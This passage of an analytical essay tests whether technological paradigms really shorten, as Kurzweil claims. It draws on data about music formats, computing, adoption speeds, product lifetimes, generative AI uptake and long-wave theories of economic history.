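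The start and end dates are also uncertain. RCA launched a vinyl record in 1930, but the format became a commercial success only after Columbia introduced the long-playing record in 1948, and counting from then shortens the vinyl cycle to 71 years. Coccia calls vinyl nearly dead based on 2019 revenue of a few million, but that figure covers only singles. Vinyl albums earned about half a billion dollars in the United States that year, not far behind CDs, and have since overtaken them. He also ends the cassette cycle in 2005 in one calculation and 2008 in another.

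The years when one format overtook another are firmer, and they mark where each regime starts and ends. By Coccia's figures, CD revenue passed cassette revenue in 1991, downloads passed CDs in 2012, and streaming passed downloads in 2015. Downloads therefore led for three years, the shortest regime in any of these lineages. If downloads and streaming are counted together as music delivered over the internet, there is no three-year regime. Together they passed CDs in 2011, so CDs led for 20 years and internet delivery has led for the 15 years since.

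### How today's leaders compare with their predecessors

These dates allow a simple test of the ten-year halving time. If it holds, the current leader in each field should have lasted for the previous leader's lifetime, halved once for every ten years between their start dates.

| Current leader | Previous leader | Predicted lifetime | Led so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Separate transistors, 9 years | 4.8 years | 58 years |
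| Jet engines | Piston engines, 40 years | 2.5 years | 66 years |
| Electric arc steel, United States | Basic oxygen, 32 years | 3.5 years | 24 years |
| Music streaming | Downloads, 3 years | 2.4 years | 11 years |

All four current leaders have already lasted more than four times as long as predicted, and none has been displaced. Three have led for longer than the technologies they replaced. Right-censoring can't explain these long runs, because it makes recent regimes look shorter than they are.

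The test is rough because each prediction depends on a single predecessor. It can rule out lifetimes halving every ten years in these fields, but it is much too weak to rule out a slow decline. If lifetimes halved every century, the electric arc furnace would lead for about 26 years, and it has led for only 24 so far.

### Studies that cover several industries

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman looked for a common pattern across industries, using records from cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982), the mid-sized computers that came between mainframes and personal computers. In their model, a breakthrough sets off an "era of ferment", during which firms try many competing designs. One design eventually becomes the standard, and firms then make small improvements to it until the next breakthrough.

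They found that a single standard generally emerged, except where patents prevented it. The breakthrough design never became the standard, and sales always peaked after the standard had appeared. So the date of a breakthrough is a poor guide to when the resulting regime begins.

They hypothesized that when a series of breakthroughs each builds on skills that firms already have, each era of ferment should be shorter than the one before, because firms have less to learn. Shorter eras of ferment would not make paradigms shorter-lived. If breakthroughs kept arriving at the same intervals, each standard would lead for longer because firms would settle on it sooner.

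The gaps between successive technologies appear to have lengthened in two of these industries. Cement makers adopted the rotary kiln in the 1890s and Thomas Edison's much longer version in 1909, but American plants took up the next major advance, which uses exhaust gas to preheat the raw material, only around 1970. They still use rotary kilns. Window glass manufacturers first used machines to draw large cylinders of glass in 1903 and flat sheets in 1917, 14 years later. Another 42 years passed before Pilkington announced the float process, in which molten glass spreads out on a bath of liquid tin, in 1959. It remains the standard method 67 years later. Short lists of famous inventions tend to leave out industries like these.

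The best evidence for acceleration across several markets comes from *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), by the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis. They followed 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, display screens, desktop printers and data transfer. They reported that new technologies arrived more often over time.

That finding is about gaps between successive technologies, many of which never took the lead. Plasma screens competed with liquid-crystal displays and lost, and magneto-optical disks never displaced hard drives. The cathode-ray tube dominated television for half a century, and inkjet and laser printers have shared the printer market since the 1980s. These examples are also all from electronics, where one would most expect new approaches to come quickly.

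Sood and Tellis also found that performance did not follow smooth S-curves. It stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the performance of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed. Kurzweil's theory depends on a paradigm levelling off as it nears its limit, so that a successor can take over. If plateaus are common in the middle of a technology's life, levelling off is a weak sign that the paradigm is about to end.

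### Whether each paradigm improved faster than the last

The theoretical argument for shorter lifetimes starts from faster improvement, and computing has the longest record against which to check it. In his 2001 essay Kurzweil fits the twentieth-century data on computer speed per dollar with the formula

$$\log_{10}(\text{calculations per second per } \$1{,}000) = 6 \times 3.4^{(t-1900)/100} - 11,$$

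where $t$ is the calendar year. Its doubling time in years is

$$\frac{4.1}{3.4^{(t-1900)/100}},$$

which comes to 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. The doubling time itself halves every 57 years. So if every computing paradigm had the same range of improvement, his own fit would imply that lifetimes halve about every 57 years, nearly six times more slowly than he claims for paradigm shifts.

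The acceleration also did not continue. The formula predicts almost 18 doublings in the 18 years after Kurzweil's 2005 book, but his 2024 book reports an increase equal to about 13.5 doublings. The total increase was therefore smaller than predicted by a factor of nearly twenty.

The economist William Nordhaus found a different pattern. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) estimates that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the Second World War, a doubling every 30 years, and then improved by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling every 19 months. The published version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), estimates that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used, and places a major break in the trend around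 the war.

On this account, progress sped up once, when electronics arrived, and the data can be explained without a further acceleration with each new component. The disagreement with Kurzweil is largest for the early years. His formula gives a gain of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone, compared with Nordhaus's estimate of about tenfold for the century. Jurvetson, who uses a chart like Kurzweil's, argues that neither the Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the trend. The pre-war record is weak evidence for any theory of acceleration, because there are few early machines and no easy way to compare a clerk with a calculator.

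In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran the most careful statistical test. They used six data series, one for performance and one for cost in each of information storage, transmission and processing. Five go back to the nineteenth century, and each series spans several paradigms. Storage, for example, goes from punched cards through tape and magnetic disks to optical discs. The researchers kept only points that set a new record, so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines would not distort the result.

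They then fitted a family of curves in which one number, $\lambda$, decides the shape. If $\lambda$ is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If $\lambda$ is negative, the doubling time shrinks in a straight line:

$$\text{doubling time} = \ln 2 \times |\lambda| \times (t_s - t),$$

and reaches zero at a finite date $t_s$, so the curve is hyperbolic. In all six series $\lambda$ was negative by a statistically significant amount. The estimates of $t_s$ were too uncertain to mean anything, and Nagy and colleagues point out that growth must change course before then, because infinite performance is physically impossible.

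If we also assume that every paradigm improves by the same factor $R$ before it is replaced, this curve implies that each paradigm takes up a fixed share, $1 - R^{-|\lambda|}$, of the time left until $t_s$. Successive lifetimes would then shrink by a constant factor, as milestone lists seem to show.

Other curves fitted about as well but have different implications for lifetimes. A curve with a single break, in which growth switches once from a slow exponential to a faster one, scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures after a penalty for its extra parameters. If the range is fixed, lifetimes under this curve would shorten once and then stay level. Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, did worse than the hyperbola on four of the six. Nagy and colleagues consider the differences too small to choose between the curves. They doubt that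 the single-break curve would predict well, because the model doesn't rule out further breaks. Unlike Nordhaus, they don't treat the break dates as technological revolutions.

So information technology as a whole did improve at an increasing rate over the twentieth century. The series end by the mid-2000s, when the impression of acceleration was strongest. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for the field, also said that progress seemed to be accelerating, though it put the growth of the scientific literature at only 15% a year.

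Outside information technology, steady rates of improvement seem to be the rule. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 kinds of technology and found that each improved by a roughly constant percentage every year. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the approach to 1,757 technologies that cover nearly the whole American patent system. It defined each technology as a group of inventions that do the same thing using the same knowledge and scientific principles, which is close to the definition of a paradigm.

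The estimated rates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to well over 100% for some kinds of network software. The American technology-policy institute ITIF (2020) reports that more than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. A thousandfold improvement takes about 59 years at 12.5% and more than 360 at 1.9%. Most technologies would therefore need many decades to exhaust a large range of possible improvement, however fast computing improves. The rates are inferred from patterns in patents filed between 1976 and 2015, not measured directly from performance. Each technology also has a single rate for the whole period, so the estimates can't show whether a paradigm sped up or slowed down.

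### Why faster improvement did not bring shorter regimes

In computing, improvement became much faster, yet the current paradigm has led for longer than any before it. Both can be true if later paradigms have more room to improve. One can check whether they do by applying Nordhaus's average improvement of 55% a year to the time each paradigm led.

| Paradigm | Years in the lead | Improvement while leading |
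|---|---|---|
| Relays | 5 | 9-fold |
| Vacuum tubes | 14 | 460-fold |
| Separate transistors | 9 | 50-fold |
| Integrated circuits, up to 2001 | 33 | 1.9 million-fold |

By 2001 chips had improved about 4,000 times more than vacuum tubes did in their whole era, so the range of improvement was far from fixed across paradigms. The average rate ignores differences between the paradigms, but no plausible adjustment for them would eliminate this gap.

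The chip had so much room to improve partly because engineers could work on it in many ways at once. They shrank the transistors and redesigned the machines around them. Kurzweil's examples include pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last, and caches, which keep frequently used data close at hand. A vacuum tube, by contrast, is a glass bulb with a hot wire inside, which limited how small and reliable designers could make it.

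A technology is also harder to replace when it is improving fast. Suppose a new kind of computer would be a hundred times better than today's chips, but needs ten years of development before anyone can sell it. If chips improve by 55% a year in the meantime, they will be 80 times better by then, and the new computer will be only about 1.25 times better than they are. If chips improved by 3% a year, it would be 74 times better. Developers of nanotube, optical and DNA computers have had to compete with improving silicon chips since before Kurzweil listed these technologies.

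Fisher and Pry, who built an early model of how one technology replaces another, argued in a 1971 passage quoted by Coccia that the speed of a substitution measures how unequal the competitors are and is not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance. When an incumbent and its rivals both improve quickly, the incumbent may not be replaced.

Finally, a paradigm can reach its limit and keep the lead because nothing better is available. Piston engines lost long-distance travel once aircraft neared speeds at which propellers stop working well, because jets were available to replace them. Jets soon reached their own limit near the speed of sound, and airliners today cruise no faster than the Boeing 707 did. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise for airlines to want many. Manufacturers kept improving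 the subsonic jet in other ways, such as fuel economy, and it has now led for more than sixty years.

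## Speed of adoption and the market life of products

Kurzweil bases his forecast of ever-faster paradigm shifts on a chart, "Mass Use of Inventions", that plots how many years seven inventions took to reach a quarter of Americans. Electricity took 46 years and the Web seven. When he presented the chart in a talk, Kurzweil (2006) described the paradigm shift rate as the rate at which people introduce new ways of doing things and adopt new technologies. He called the trend in adoption better than exponential.

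The chart measures how long each of the seven technologies took to reach a quarter of Americans, not how long each one lasted. The telephone reached that level in 1911, and landlines then dominated for most of a century. Television reached it in 1952, and the cathode-ray tube dominated for another fifty years.

Even as a measure of adoption, the trend is much slower than Kurzweil's halving every ten years. Adoption time fell from 46 years to seven between 1873 and 1991, which is 2.7 halvings, or one every 43 years. Only the last three entries come close to his rate. Adoption time fell from 16 years for the personal computer to seven for the Web, or one halving every 13 years.

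### Start dates, prices and wires

Someone who draws such a chart has to decide when each invention began. Kurzweil starts radio in 1897 and television in 1926, when inventors were still demonstrating prototypes. He starts the mobile phone in 1983, when the first American network opened to customers, and the Web in 1991, when anyone with an internet connection could begin to use it. The table keeps his dates for reaching a quarter of Americans and applies one rule to all seven. For the three latest inventions, the third column uses the invention dates of the WIPO economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, who put the personal computer and the mobile phone in 1973 and the internet in 1983. (WIPO is the United Nations agency for intellectual property.)

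| Invention | Years on Kurzweil's chart | Years from invention | Years from first public sale or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 46 | 46 | 37 (from 1882) |
| Telephone | 35 | 35 | 33 (from 1878) |
| Radio | 31 | 31 | 8 (from 1920) |
| Television | 26 | 26 | 11 (from 1941) |
| Personal computer | 16 | 18 | 16 (from 1975) |
| Mobile phone | 13 | 23 | 13 (from 1983) |
| Web | 7 | 15 (internet) | 7 (from 1991) |

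Adoption times measured from invention still fall, but they halve only about every 68 years. Those measured from the first public sale or service drop sharply between the telephone and radio but show no clear trend afterwards. Radio spread about as fast as the Web did seventy years later. Television's adoption time would be even shorter if it excluded the Second World War, when American factories made no sets.

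The choice of inventions also matters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published similar figures in its 1996 annual report, and its list included the car at 55 years, the video recorder at 34 and the microwave oven at 30, none of which are in Kurzweil's chart. The video recorder and the microwave date from the early 1950s, yet they took longer than television, which was a quarter of a century older. The video recorder's figure depends on which date is used for its invention. *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011), a post on the biotechnology blog Synthesis, also uses 1952 and notes that few people adopted the video recorder for several decades. A quarter of American homes had one by about 1985, which is 33 years after 1952, but 13 years after Philips's first home machine of 1972 and ten after Sony's Betamax of 1975.

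Prices explain some of the differences in how quickly inventions were adopted. According to a passage that Synthesis quotes, the prices of electricity and motor vehicles took about seventy years to fall tenfold, while those of computers took 35. (The computer prices must be per machine, since the cost of a calculation fell far more.) Households buy a machine sooner when its price falls faster, whatever the machine does.

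The need to build wires and roads explains more of the difference in adoption speed. Electricity and the telephone needed a line to every house. The Web reached people who already had a computer and a telephone line, so its seven-year adoption time excludes the decades spent installing both. A chart that ends with the Web therefore compares technologies that needed new networks with one that used existing networks.

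### From invention to first use

Frank Lynn's 1966 report for a US government commission on technology and automation was an early systematic study of the lag between invention and use. He dated twenty major innovations and divided each one's path to market into an incubation period, before anyone saw a commercial use for it, and a development period after that.

| Period | Incubation | Development | Total |
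|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

In Lynn's cases, the total time from discovery to product halved about every 37 years. Nearly all of the fall came from incubation, the time people took to notice that a discovery was useful. Development, the time they took to turn it into a product, was almost as long after the Second World War as around 1900. Lynn's list ends in the mid-1960s, so if he sorted his cases by date of discovery, right-censoring explains part of the decline. *Time for a Change*, a survey of how innovations spread, cites a larger analysis by Gerhard Mensch of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the step from invention to innovation typically took fifteen to forty years.

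In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies arrived in each of 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that a country adopts a technology sooner if its people are better educated, if it trades more openly, if it has a certain type of government and if it has already adopted the predecessor technology. They attribute the faster spread of technologies since the Second World War to countries becoming more alike in these respects, and little of it to the technologies themselves. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converge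 three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. Countries catching up with each other would shorten the average lag even if the leading countries adopted no faster than before.

Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 41 years. The lag is 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. For advanced economies alone, it halves about every 102 years. Averages for individual technologies vary so much that almost any trend could appear in a short list. The basic oxygen process for making steel, invented in 1950, and the personal computer, invented in 1973, both took 14 years to reach the average country in the sample. The internet took six years, wind power 23 and solar power 56.

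One of their results does match Kurzweil's pace. For technologies invented after 1990, the lag falls by 5.7% a year, which halves it every 12 years, and in advanced economies it halves every ten. But the sample includes only three such technologies, all successive generations of mobile networks. Fink and colleagues advise caution about the figure for advanced economies, which comes from 12 observations.

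| Network generation | Launched | Average lag | Arrival implied by the lag | First year of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1991 | 8 years | 1999 | 2000 |
| Third | 2001 | 7 years | 2008 | 2007 |
| Fourth | 2009 | 2 years | 2011 | 2012 |

Each implied arrival falls within a year of the first year in the data. Fink and colleagues infer arrival dates from the shape of each country's growth curve, so the dates need not match the start of the data. But when the data leave out a network's first years, the estimate depends largely on when the data begin. The same is true of the electric car, which is dated from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Its lag is 37 years, with a standard deviation of one, which implies arrival in 2010, the year its data begin. The rapid decline after 1990 may therefore reflect how soon statisticians began counting each network.

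Right-censoring works in the same direction. The data end in 2023, so no country can have a recorded lag of more than 14 years for a network launched in 2009.

### How fast products spread through homes

Invention dates cause so much trouble that a better method starts the clock once people have begun to buy. Christophe Van den Bulte, a marketing scholar, did this in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), using records of 31 electrical household products in the United States from 1923 to 1996. He fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each product. The curve's slope, $s$, determines how long a product takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual ceiling:

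$$\text{spread time} = \frac{\ln 81}{s} \approx \frac{4.4}{s}$$

Products spread faster over time. One that reached 5% of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and one that reached 5% in 1980 took half as long, 6.9 years. But the spread time is falling more and more slowly, because the slope of the adoption curve rises by a roughly fixed 0.09 every ten years. At that pace, the slope would take around seventy years to double from its 1980 level of about 0.64, which is what it would take to halve the spread time again.

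Van den Bulte found that almost all the variation in speed between products came from rising purchasing power, the business cycle, changes in the population, and the kinds of product on sale. Products with several competing standards, such as personal computers and video recorders, spread faster than others and appear only late in the data. After accounting for these factors, he found no remaining trend in speed.

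Adoption did speed up, but not because the technologies were newer. Kurzweil could reply that technology makes households richer, so income is part of his feedback loop. That may be right, but it ties the speed of adoption to the growth of incomes. Van den Bulte's adoption speeds rose by about 2% a year, which is close to the growth of American income per person in the same decades and well short of the 7% needed to double every ten years.

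He also found that radio, television and the mobile phone, which all needed large investments in transmitters or networks, spread faster than other products once 5% of households had them. Building a network delays the start of adoption, but once it is in place, little holds buyers back.

Other researchers disagree about whether diffusion has accelerated. Bento and Wilson (2016) summarise the dispute in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*. Stremersch and colleagues found no acceleration across many consumer durables, and Kohli and colleagues found no shortening of the incubation time before launch, but Golder and Tellis found that products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner than earlier ones. The researchers timed different stages of a product's history, and sales can take off sooner without growing any faster afterwards.

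### The early years of energy technologies

Bento and Wilson measured what they call a technology's formative phase, the years between its first repeated commercial production and its adoption by 2.5% of potential users. Household studies mostly miss this phase, when firms try out rival designs and the factories, rules and suppliers needed for a mass market develop. Their sample has 16 energy technologies, defined broadly enough to include bicycles and mobile phones.

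By central estimates, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average, ranging from four years for fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining method, to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Using the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end raises the average to 75 years. For the steam engine, possible end dates range from 1727 to 1880, depending on whether the end is judged by falling costs or by the number of engines built.

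Bento and Wilson see no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. The steam engine's long phase is a single case that makes the past look slow. The four shortest phases were those of catalytic cracking (four years), jet aircraft (seven), coal power (nine) and nuclear power (13). Coal power is a much older technology, but the other three date from the 1940s and 1950s and had military or state backing. The four technologies that reached the market most recently took longer, with mobile phones taking 14 years, wind power 15, compact fluorescent lamps 20 and electric bicycles 35. Their average of 21 years almost equals the mean for the whole sample.

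The length of a technology's formative phase seems to depend more on how well the technology fits what already exists than on when it appeared. Technologies that could directly replace an older one, as wind turbines could on an existing electricity grid, had shorter formative phases than those that needed new infrastructure and habits. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies into these groups by judgement and studied only technologies that eventually succeeded. Failed ones might have had much longer formative phases, or never completed them.

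### Rivals arrive sooner

The steepest decline in this literature is in the time before competitors enter a new product's market. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States and measured how long the first seller had the market to itself. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. If those figures represent about 1900 and 1976, the time before rivals entered halved about every 23 years.

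Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed. Companies therefore have much less time to recover the costs of a new product before others copy it, which may be much of what managers mean when they say that everything moves faster now.

Rivals who copy a product do not end its paradigm, and they may prolong it. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, and Compaq announced a compatible machine the next year. IBM soon lost control of the design, but it became the standard for desktop computers, and its descendants remain the standard more than forty years later. Because many firms were improving the same design, it was harder for a different kind of computer to compete.

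### How long products stay on sale

Product lifetimes are more relevant to the question, since they run from introduction to withdrawal. In 1994 the marketing scholar Barry Bayus reviewed the evidence on whether product life cycles were getting shorter and found little support for the idea. In his view, firms were launching more products without withdrawing them any sooner, so buyers saw more variety and mistook it for faster turnover.

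An increase in product launches can be mistaken for a shortening of product lifetimes. If firms launch 100 models a year and each stays on sale for four years, shops carry 400 models and 100 disappear each year. If firms launch 200 a year with the same lifetime, shops carry 800 and 200 disappear each year. Twice as many products come and go, but each still lasts four years.

In *An Analysis of Product Lifetimes in a Technologically Dynamic Industry*, Bayus (1998) directly measured the lifetimes of desktop personal computer models introduced between 1974 and 1992. Using failure-time analysis, which allows for right-censoring, he found that neither the models nor the technologies they were built on had become shorter-lived. He also found that manufacturers had not systematically cut the life cycles of products within their own lines.

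He traced the impression of shorter lives to newcomers. Firms that entered the industry later tended to sell computers based on existing technology, and those computers had shorter lifetimes than the established firms' products. This is to be expected, because a firm that adopts a processor halfway through its useful life has only the other half left to sell it in. Suppose an established firm's models last four years and a newcomer's last two. If newcomers' share of all models grows from 10% to 60%, the industry average falls from 3.8 years to 2.8, even though each firm's models last as long as before.

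Bayus's data cover one industry and stop in 1992, before the Web, so product lives could have shortened since. A computer model is also much smaller than a paradigm. But the desktop computer market of the 1980s is the kind people have in mind when they claim that products don't last, and the claim failed there.

### The spread of generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, has become the standard example of fast adoption. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. WIPO adds in the foreword that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a month. The usual source for that number is an estimate by the bank UBS of monthly users in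 January 2023, two months after release.

The comparison across countries mixes two quantities. For older technologies, the lag is a statistical model's estimate of the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in each economy. ChatGPT's lag of a few days is measured from the release of a finished product to its first users. Fink and colleagues did not include generative AI among the 31 technologies they modeled. They date solar power from the first working cell in 1954, and dating generative AI the same way would mean starting from an earlier research system, which would give a lag of years instead of days.

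WIPO credits the speed to digital infrastructure that was already in place, and it warns against expecting the same elsewhere. Solar power took more than half a century to gain a material share of its market, and one low-carbon way of making iron took sixty years to reach one percent. Regulation also affects how fast the same technology spreads. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa's approval process was simpler.

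Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made a fairer comparison. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT.

| Technology | Share who used it about three years later |
|---|---|
| Personal computer (1984) | 19.7% |
| Internet (1998) | 30.1% |
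| Generative AI (2025) | 54.6% |

Generative AI spread faster than either of the other two technologies on this measure. Its lead is smaller at work, where the first survey, in 2024, found that it had spread about as fast as the personal computer. Price explains some of the overall gap, since anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, while the cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565. The table also shows how much the measured speed of adoption depends on whether one counts users or owners. Almost a fifth of working-age Americans were using personal computers by 1984, many of them at work, but in Kurzweil's chart the computer does not reach a quarter of the population until 1991.

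Figures for firms depend even more on what the survey asks. In 2025 about one American firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. Late that year the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share was nearly one in five.

These figures give no indication of how long generative AI, or any particular way of building it, will keep its lead. Its fast adoption is mostly evidence that the necessary phones, computers and networks were already in place.

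### When adoption speeds up and lifetimes do not

Faster adoption can still shorten a paradigm's lifetime a little. In the earlier example, a paradigm needs 40 years to reach its limit and its users need another 20 to leave it. If the switching time halves every ten years, it falls to 2.5 years after three decades, and the lifetime falls from 60 years to 42.5. If the whole lifetime halved every ten years, it would fall to 7.5 years. However quickly users switch, the lifetime can't drop below 40 years unless the paradigm also reaches its limit sooner or a better successor appears early.

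The larger effect is on how much warning people get. On Van den Bulte's curves, a successor takes about seven years to go from 10% to 50% of its eventual market at the speed of 1946, and about three and a half at the speed of 1980. The old technology may have led for just as long either way. But at the 1980 speed, a supplier who waits until the successor is plainly succeeding has half as much time to retrain staff and replace equipment, and will remember the change as sudden.

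## Long waves, general-purpose technologies and patents

Adoption and product data cover one technology at a time. Some economists instead divide the history of whole economies into long waves, periods of several decades in which one group of technologies drives growth. The best-known version has five waves lasting 60, 55, 50, 40 and 30 years, and people often cite it as evidence that technological eras are getting shorter.

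The idea goes back to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff, who in 1925 described cycles of roughly half a century in prices, wages, interest rates and output in France, Britain and the United States. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later attributed them to innovation. In his account, a cluster of new industries sets off a long boom, which fades as the industries mature and profitable investments run out, until another cluster starts the next boom. He expected the length of each wave to vary with the particular innovations, the industries that responded to them and the state of finance.

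### The series that shortens

The idea that long waves are getting shorter became popular through The Economist's *Catch the wave* (1999). Its chart starts the waves in 1785, 1845, 1900, 1950 and 1990. The article argues that waves were shrinking from 50–60 years to 30–40 because governments and companies had begun to search systematically for new technologies in the early twentieth century and their tools kept improving. It adds that the fifth wave, built on semiconductors, fibre optics, genetics and software, "may last no more than 25-30 years".

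That last figure was a forecast, made when the fifth wave was about a decade old. Later versions of the chart present it as an observation. World Economic Forum's *Waves of change* (2021) shows six waves since 1785, and The Geography of Transport Systems' *Long Wave Cycles of Innovation* starts the sixth in 2020, the year the 1999 chart forecast the fifth would end. Only the first four lengths describe completed waves, and they fall from 60 years to 40. Across those four, wave length halves about every 280 years, and even with the forecast included, halving still takes roughly two centuries.

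The Slovak scholar Daniel Šmihula argues for a steeper decline. *The waves of the technological innovations of the modern age* (Šmihula, 2009) lists waves lasting 180, 100, 60, 45 and "30 years?", measured from the start of one technological revolution to the start of the next. He finds it strange that most economists have insisted on waves of equal length, since he thinks technical progress is accelerating.

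Much of the decline in wave length that Šmihula reports comes from two choices. He begins in 1600 with a financial and agricultural revolution that most other datings leave out, so his series starts with a wave of 180 years. He also merges two waves that the British economist Christopher Freeman keeps apart, water-powered industry from 1780 and steam-powered industry from 1848. Šmihula merges them because he attributes the slump of about 1800–1815, which led others to see a break, to the Napoleonic Wars. He may be right about the slump, but the merger turns waves of 68 and 47 years into one of 100. He says that his dates are for guidance only, and that most theorists accept the clustering of innovations perhaps "more intuitively than scientifically".

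He took the 2008 financial crisis as a sign that the information wave was ending. He expected a biomedical and hydrogen revolution to begin between 2015 and 2020 and to last, with its applications, until about 2035. Biomedicine has made large advances since then, but neither it nor hydrogen has replaced computing as the leading sector for investment.

### Perez's five revolutions

The most influential alternative dating is Carlota Perez's. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Perez (2009) defines a technological revolution as a set of interdependent new technologies that also transforms the rest of the economy. She treats television, with its broadcasters, set makers and advertisers, as a single technology system, and a revolution links many such systems. Each revolution brings a techno-economic paradigm, a shared model of best practice that firms in older industries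 also adopt. She borrowed the term "paradigm" from Dosi, but her unit is much larger than his.

She starts each revolution with what she calls a big bang, one event that made the new opportunities visible.

| Year | Event | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens at Cromford, England | 58 |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* locomotive runs its trials for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | 46 |
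| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | 33 |
| 1908 | The first Model T leaves Ford's factory in Detroit | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor | 55 so far |

The first three gaps shrink by about a quarter each time. Extending that trend from 1908 would have put the next revolution in the early 1930s. It came in 1971, after the longest gap in the series, and its successor had not clearly arrived by 2026. Moving the last event to the invention of the transistor in 1947 changes the gaps to 58, 46, 33 and 39 years, with 79 years since, so the gaps still don't keep shrinking.

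Perez's dates differ from those of earlier writers because she follows how each technological revolution spreads, whereas Kondratieff and Schumpeter looked for upswings and downswings in the economy. The next table compares her dating with four others, including a textbook scheme from The Open University's *Waves of change?*.

| Dating | Starts of the waves | Years between starts | Latest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
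| The Economist | 1785, 1845, 1900, 1950, 1990 | 60, 55, 50, 40 | 30 years (forecast) |
| Šmihula | 1600, 1780, 1880, 1940, 1985 | 180, 100, 60, 45 | 30 years (forecast) |
| Freeman | 1780, 1848, 1895, 1941, 1973 | 68, 47, 46, 32 | 53 years so far |
| Perez | 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908, 1971 | 58, 46, 33, 63 | 55 years so far |
| The Open University | 1770s, 1840s, 1890s, 1920s, 1970s | 70, 50, 30, 50 | about 30 years, then life sciences (tentative) |

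The gaps between Freeman's waves shrink as steadily as The Economist's until the last one, which is already longer than the three before it. If the gaps came in random order, four of them would fall from longest to shortest one time in 24, and three of them one time in six. A run of four would be only modest evidence of a trend even if the dates were measurements, and they are judgements, some of them made by people who already believed that progress was accelerating.

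The Open University's scheme also lets waves overlap, so the time between the starts of successive waves can differ from how long each wave lasted. Ford-style mass production runs from the 1920s to the 1990s, although the information wave begins in the 1970s. By the scheme's dates, the four finished waves lasted roughly 70, 50, 65 and 70 years. According to its notes, canals and railways are still important in many countries, even though their periods have ended.

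Perez argues that people inside a wave may feel that everything is speeding up because producers and buyers learn as a technology system matures, so later products reach the market faster and have less time to earn a profit. Air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90% of new American cars, whereas radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. Household appliances began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with the electric can-opener. If she is right, product lives shorten within each revolution and can lengthen again when the next one begins, and researchers with only twenty or thirty years of data could easily mistake the shortening for a permanent trend.

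### Whether long waves exist

Silverberg (2003) reviews the evidence in *Long Waves* and reports no general consensus on whether long waves exist or what would explain them if they do. The first difficulty is that output grows over time, so analysts have to remove a trend before looking for cycles, and their choice of trend can produce almost any long cycle.

Spectral analysis, the standard tool for finding cycles, breaks a series into regular fluctuations of different lengths and shows how strong each is. A 50-year cycle would appear as a peak, but finding it takes at least 100 to 200 years of annual data. Economic series generally contain fluctuations of every length, with the longest ones strongest, and have no such peak. Silverberg suspects that the supposed 50-year wave may be the longest fluctuation that the available records are long enough to show.

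Other researchers looked for waves in lists of major innovations. Even if innovations arrived at random around some average rate, they would occasionally cluster by chance. Silverberg and his colleague Bart Verspagen found more clustering than chance would produce, but no regular spacing between the clusters. Nobody has shown, then, that Perez's revolutions come at regular or shrinking intervals.

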